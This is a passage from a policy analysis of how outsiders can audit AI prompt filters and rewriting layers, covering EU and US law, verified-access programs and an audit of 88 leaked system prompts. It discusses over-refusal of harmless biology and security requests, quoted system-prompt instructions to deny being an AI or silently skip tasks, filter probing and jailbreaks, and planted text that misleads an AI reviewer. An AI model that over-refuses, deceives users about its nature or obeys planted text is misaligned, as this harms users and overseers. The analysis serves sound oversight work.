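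Eighty bits are still enough to harm someone, since a single "true" could reveal that a named person had asked about an abortion. The provider and the auditor would have to agree in advance to ask only about totals. Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers, which poses far fewer risks than a chat log. The owner of the data can plant text meant to mislead the AI reviewer. The system can't prevent this, but it does record what the reviewer read. A screening layer's log would be particularly hard to handle because it is full of messages that users wrote to manipulate a language model.

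A classifier-only endpoint carries the greatest risk of teaching attackers where the filter's boundary lies, especially if it returns numerical scores. An endpoint that returned only yes or no would add less risk, because any customer can already see whether the service blocks a request. But it would still let attackers probe the filter without risking suspension, so the provider should limit the number of queries and give access only to auditors it has identified.

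Casper and colleagues point to precedents for controlling leaks. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors work under confidentiality rules with legal penalties. They add that a developer's own employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them. A provider still worried about leaks could release only totals from a sealed test. The auditor would learn how often the filter fails but not on which requests, and so couldn't tell the provider what to fix.

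## What do laws and agreements let outside auditors see?

A provider can refuse any test that needs its cooperation, such as a sealed test or one that samples its logs, unless a law or an agreement requires it to help. The laws that come closest to requiring this are the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act (DSA) and two US state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU laws let regulators learn a good deal about screening and rewriting layers, but the public and independent researchers can learn much less.

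| | AI Act and its Code of Practice | DSA, for ChatGPT's search function | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the provider disclose the layer? | To regulators; the public gets a summary at most | Yes, if prompt screening counts as content moderation | Only within a general account of safeguards against catastrophe |
| Must it publish error rates? | No | Yes, on the same condition | No |
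| May outsiders test the layer? | Evaluators whom the provider selects | A yearly auditor; vetted researchers can request data | No right to test |
| Can users contest a decision? | No | Not a single blocked prompt | No |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, lists four: evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping it secure. None of the four mentions filters. The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A voluntary Code of Practice describes the duties in more detail, and companies can follow it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic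 and Google signed it, and Meta declined.

The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard. A company that relies on a filter must describe it to the AI Office, including its limitations and how safeguards differ between versions of the model. The company must also provide the system prompt and, on request, a detailed account of how the software components around the model feed into one another. That account is the disclosure most likely to reveal a rewriting layer.

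The company publishes only a summary of its report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Even the full report to the AI Office need not contain a false-positive rate, because the Code's tests concern how well safeguards prevent harm. The Code's preamble encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but it does not require companies to measure this. A company that blocked nearly all biology questions, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5, could comply without counting how many were harmless.

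The Code's rules on outside evaluators are more useful. Companies must normally have qualified outsiders test a model before release, and the Code suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most risks. A company can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, selected evaluators get free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, which serves as a control model that ordinary customers lack.

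The company may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing or for publishing what they find, and it can usually delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These protections would help auditors who now risk suspension for sending borderline prompts. But the company chooses the evaluators, using criteria it publishes, and the access exists for studying systemic risk, so a chemistry department that wanted to count false refusals would have a weak claim to it.

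The Code also leaves out most companies that run filters. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. A firm that uses another company's model and adds its own screening layer is outside the Code, and usually outside the AI Office's direct supervision. Under the amending regulation that the European Parliament and Council (2026) adopted in July, the Office alone supervises AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, with some exceptions. National authorities supervise most of the rest.

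One part of the amended Act does deal with filters directly. New bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented took effect on December 2, 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The bans also cover general-purpose image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists prompt guardrails, content classification and filtering as possible safeguards, and measures count as adequate only if they "demonstrably" prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Recitals aren't binding, but providers now have a strong reason to keep evidence of their filters' recall, though they don't have to publish it.

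Testing such a filter from outside carries legal risk, because a test that gets past the filter produces an illegal image. The regulation allows red-teaming where national law already provides a defense for it, so a tester's legal position depends on the country.

The Act gives users little information about screening and rewriting. Providers must now tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and mark generated content as artificial, but they need not say that a classifier flagged the prompt or a rewriter changed it. The Act's right to an explanation covers decisions made with high-risk systems in fields such as hiring and credit, so it wouldn't normally apply to a blocked question. EU data protection law lets people contest fully automated decisions that affect them significantly. Losing an account might qualify, but a single refused answer almost certainly wouldn't.

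### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to be classified this way, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web. After the August decisions, ChatGPT, Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were the only services in the category, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

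ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may not cover its ordinary chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the figure of 159.1 million counts users of search and that the decision doesn't distinguish between ChatGPT's functions. They argue that chat could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If that reading is rejected, a prompt that ChatGPT answers without searching the web could fall outside rules that would cover the same prompt if it did search.

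Some duties applied before the designation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires all intermediary services, including search engines, to explain their content moderation in their terms and conditions and to publish regular reports on it. Those reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated tools. None of the other laws requires services to publish anything like a false-positive rate.

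Whether the duty covers prompt screening depends on the definition of content moderation, which includes detecting material from users that breaks the service's terms. A flagged prompt fits this definition, because the user wrote it and the terms forbid some requests. The check on the model's answer fits less well, because the user didn't write the answer. Lawmakers clearly had posts and listings in mind, and the designation doesn't settle the question. Even if the duty applies, the provider chooses the indicators and how to define an error.

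From the end of December 2026, OpenAI must also assess the systemic risks of the service and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can demand relevant data and enter OpenAI's premises. The first services designated under the Act, in April 2023, published their audits about 19 months after designation. On the same schedule, ChatGPT's first audit would be published in the spring of 2028.

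Vetted researchers will be able to request internal data for studies of systemic risk, which under the DSA includes harm to freedom of expression and information. A study of false refusals therefore fits the DSA better than the Code of Practice. As a precedent, Vermeulen and Lemoine cite the group AlgorithmWatch, which is using this route to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. But a provider can object that a request endangers its security or trade secrets, and the route has been slow to produce results. In Germany, applicants withdrew six of the eight requests the national regulator had received by the end of 2025, PPC Land reports. The separate right to collect public data helps little with a chatbot, because most conversations are private.

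ChatGPT's designation as a search engine also limits what its users can do, because the DSA's rights to a statement of reasons and an internal complaint are in its sections on hosting services and online platforms. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), written before the designation, examined which of these categories suited ChatGPT. Users can still complain to a national regulator that a provider broke the Act. Germany's regulator acted on 1.3% of the complaints it received in its first year.

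### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how far third parties took part in them. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

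A classifier against chemical weapons belongs in such a framework, but the law requires no figures for its recall or false positives. The framework need not mention a layer that rewrites image prompts. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53. A company could probably use much the same text for both, so some of what it writes for the EU might become public in California.

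Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Most of the incidents the law lists involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reported for Fable 5 in June probably wouldn't have qualified, although it led to the model's suspension. The EU Code has a similar gap. A company must report a death within 10 days of learning of its model's involvement, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. A filter's failure to catch a request is at most a "near miss" if no harm follows.

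SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives some legal weight to the recall figures that companies publish, but it also makes it safer to publish none. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on January 1, 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

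### What companies agree to voluntarily

Most of what outsiders know about these layers comes from documents that companies choose to write, such as system cards. The company decides which rates to include and can change the text later, as Anthropic did with its description of Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

Government institutes see more. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI institute test major new models before and after release, and both also work with the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given the two institutes versions of its systems ranging from unprotected to fully protected. These arrangements depend on the provider's goodwill and timetable. The UK institute, for example, had only days to work on Fable 5.

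The bug bounties described earlier paid only for harmful requests that got through, not for harmless ones that the filter blocked, although reports of false refusals are safer to collect and anyone can send one. Programs for academic researchers mostly offer free API credits, which make a query-only audit cheaper but don't let researchers see the filter itself. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to teams that find and fix flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, but did not include auditing its own classifiers among the purposes.

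### Looser filters for verified users

The same announcement, in February 2026, introduced OpenAI's program of looser cybersecurity filters for verified users. A request to find vulnerabilities in code might come from the code's owner or from an attacker, and a classifier can't distinguish the two from the words alone. OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers might affect legitimate security work while it adjusted them, and decided to consider the user as well as the prompt.

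The program is now called Daybreak Access and has two levels, Blue and Red. Individuals need a paid plan and extra account security with a physical security key, and they must pass an identity check. The effect of approval depends on the model, according to OpenAI's support page.

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard filters | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals, using the Blue setting |
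| GPT-6 Astra | Standard filters | Standard filters | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard filters | Standard filters | Fewer refusals, but not on every API endpoint |

Even after approval, developers must select Daybreak for each API request to Terra, or the standard safeguards apply. The older Chat Completions endpoint always uses the standard safeguards. OpenAI warns that an ordinary answer from Terra doesn't confirm that Daybreak is on.

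Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program covers Opus and Sonnet as well as Mythos, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as more permissive for biology. This affects paired tests of Fable, which usually use Opus as the control. A university laboratory in the program could see fewer blocks from Opus than an ordinary customer, which would make Fable look stricter by comparison.

Average false-positive rates are also misleading when different users have different settings. Suppose the rate on security questions is 4% for ordinary accounts and 0.5% for verified accounts. If verified users send 5% of those questions, the overall rate is about 3.8%. If their share grows to 30%, the overall rate falls to about 3.0%, even though no classifier has changed. A provider could truthfully report fewer false refusals, while unverified programmers would see no improvement. Providers should therefore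 publish a rate for each level of access, and auditors should record the account's level, the endpoint and the request settings along with the model's name.

Verified access could also help auditors. An organization with Red approval could send Terra the same defensive security questions with and without Daybreak selected, in random order. The model and the account stay the same, so any difference in the answers would come from the looser safeguards. The test would cover only cybersecurity, and it wouldn't show whether the difference came from the classifier or from a change in the model's own willingness to answer. Still, it is closer to turning the safeguards on and off than anything an ordinary customer can do.

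People whom the program turns away have little recourse. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. In one case, OpenAI removed some Blue users' access because of its own technical fault and asked them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Approved users can ask support to look at a clearly defensive request that the filter blocked, but OpenAI promises no particular outcome.

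### The hidden instructions of 88 products

Outsiders have studied system prompts more than any other part of the rewriting layer, because people keep leaking them. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products, including chatbots, coding assistants and agents. The prompts came from six public GitHub collections of leaked and officially published texts.

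A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, first marked every instruction that might help or harm users in any of eight areas, such as privacy, honesty and safety. Six trained reviewers then checked its suggestions, and three experts settled the final labels. An instruction counted as problematic only if all three experts agreed, so the count is probably conservative. They ended with 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones. (The abstract gives a total of 3,249 instructions, which doesn't match the 2,420 labels in the body of the paper.)

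There were few problematic instructions, but they appeared in 34 of the 88 products. One was "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." Another was to draw on the user's personal information without revealing this, and a third was to skip certain tasks silently. A user who received a slightly odd answer could not have traced it to any of these instructions. The first is in tension with the EU's new duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, although a notice on the screen could still satisfy the law.

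Label counts varied widely by company. Anthropic's products averaged 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones. Venice was the only company with more problematic labels than protective ones (3.0 against 2.0), although it is one of the more open services about rewriting image prompts. Counts like these favor long prompts, and a model instructed to be honest won't necessarily be honest. The share of products with a problematic instruction fell from 67% in the first quarter of 2025 to 19% in the third, then rose to 29% in the fourth.

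The main weakness of the audit is the source of the prompts. For 38 products, no second collection held a prompt to compare, and only 22 of the other 50 had a match with more than 70% overlap. Lin and colleagues attribute the mismatches to different dates and to collections that saved different parts of a prompt. That is plausible, but independent copies still closely confirm only a quarter of the texts. The collection is also likely to be missing products that guard their prompts well, and those prompts could be better or worse. The 39% is therefore a fair description of this collection and a rough guide to the industry. It also doesn't cover classifiers, whose rules rarely leak.

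### Mandatory disclosure or secrecy

The *AISPA* audit is the best evidence for a legal duty to disclose. Companies could have published these instructions voluntarily, but outsiders mostly learned of the harmful ones through leaks. A company's own managers can also miss hidden changes. In May 2025, xAI said that an employee had made an unauthorized change to the prompt of its chatbot Grok, which had begun bringing up a political topic in unrelated conversations. The company then started publishing Grok's prompts. Lin and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly 90% of users asked for more transparency about system prompts.

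Courts have begun to hold developers responsible for the prompts they write. Lin and colleagues describe a Shanghai case in which two developers went to prison for writing system prompts that bypassed a model's ethical limits so that their companion app would produce prohibited content. Such a case is hard to bring if nobody outside the company can see the prompt.

Providers respond that disclosure would help attackers. Their best evidence is that skilled testers quickly get through filters even when they can't see the rules. The UK institute got some answers out of Fable 5 within hours, and published rules would presumably have made that easier. Anthropic gave a similar reason for hiding Fable 5's safeguard against building rival AI models. Companies also want to keep competitors from copying prompts they may have spent months refining.

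These arguments are much stronger for some disclosures than for others. An attacker gains a lot from a classifier's weights, rules or cutoff, and something from its recall on each topic, which would show where the filter is weakest. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that a service wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, or from a notice that a rewriter changed the prompt. The security argument for hiding system prompts is also weaker than it seems, because attackers can already download many of them from GitHub. Anthropic publishes the prompts of its Claude apps, and its products did best in the *AISPA* audit. That doesn't prove that publishing improves prompts, since a company with good ones has less reason to hide them.

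To be useful, a law requiring disclosure of the error rate would have to define a harmless request, or at least require separate figures for requests that break the provider's policy and requests that are actually dangerous. It would also have to specify the test set.

As a compromise, Lin and colleagues propose that independent auditors review each system prompt in confidence before release, with the public told only whether it passed. This would protect trade secrets and would have caught the instruction to deny being an AI. But prompts change often, and their average length more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. Auditors would have to recertify each prompt after every significant change. They would also have to confirm that the live service still used the approved text, which they could do with a published hash and secure hardware.
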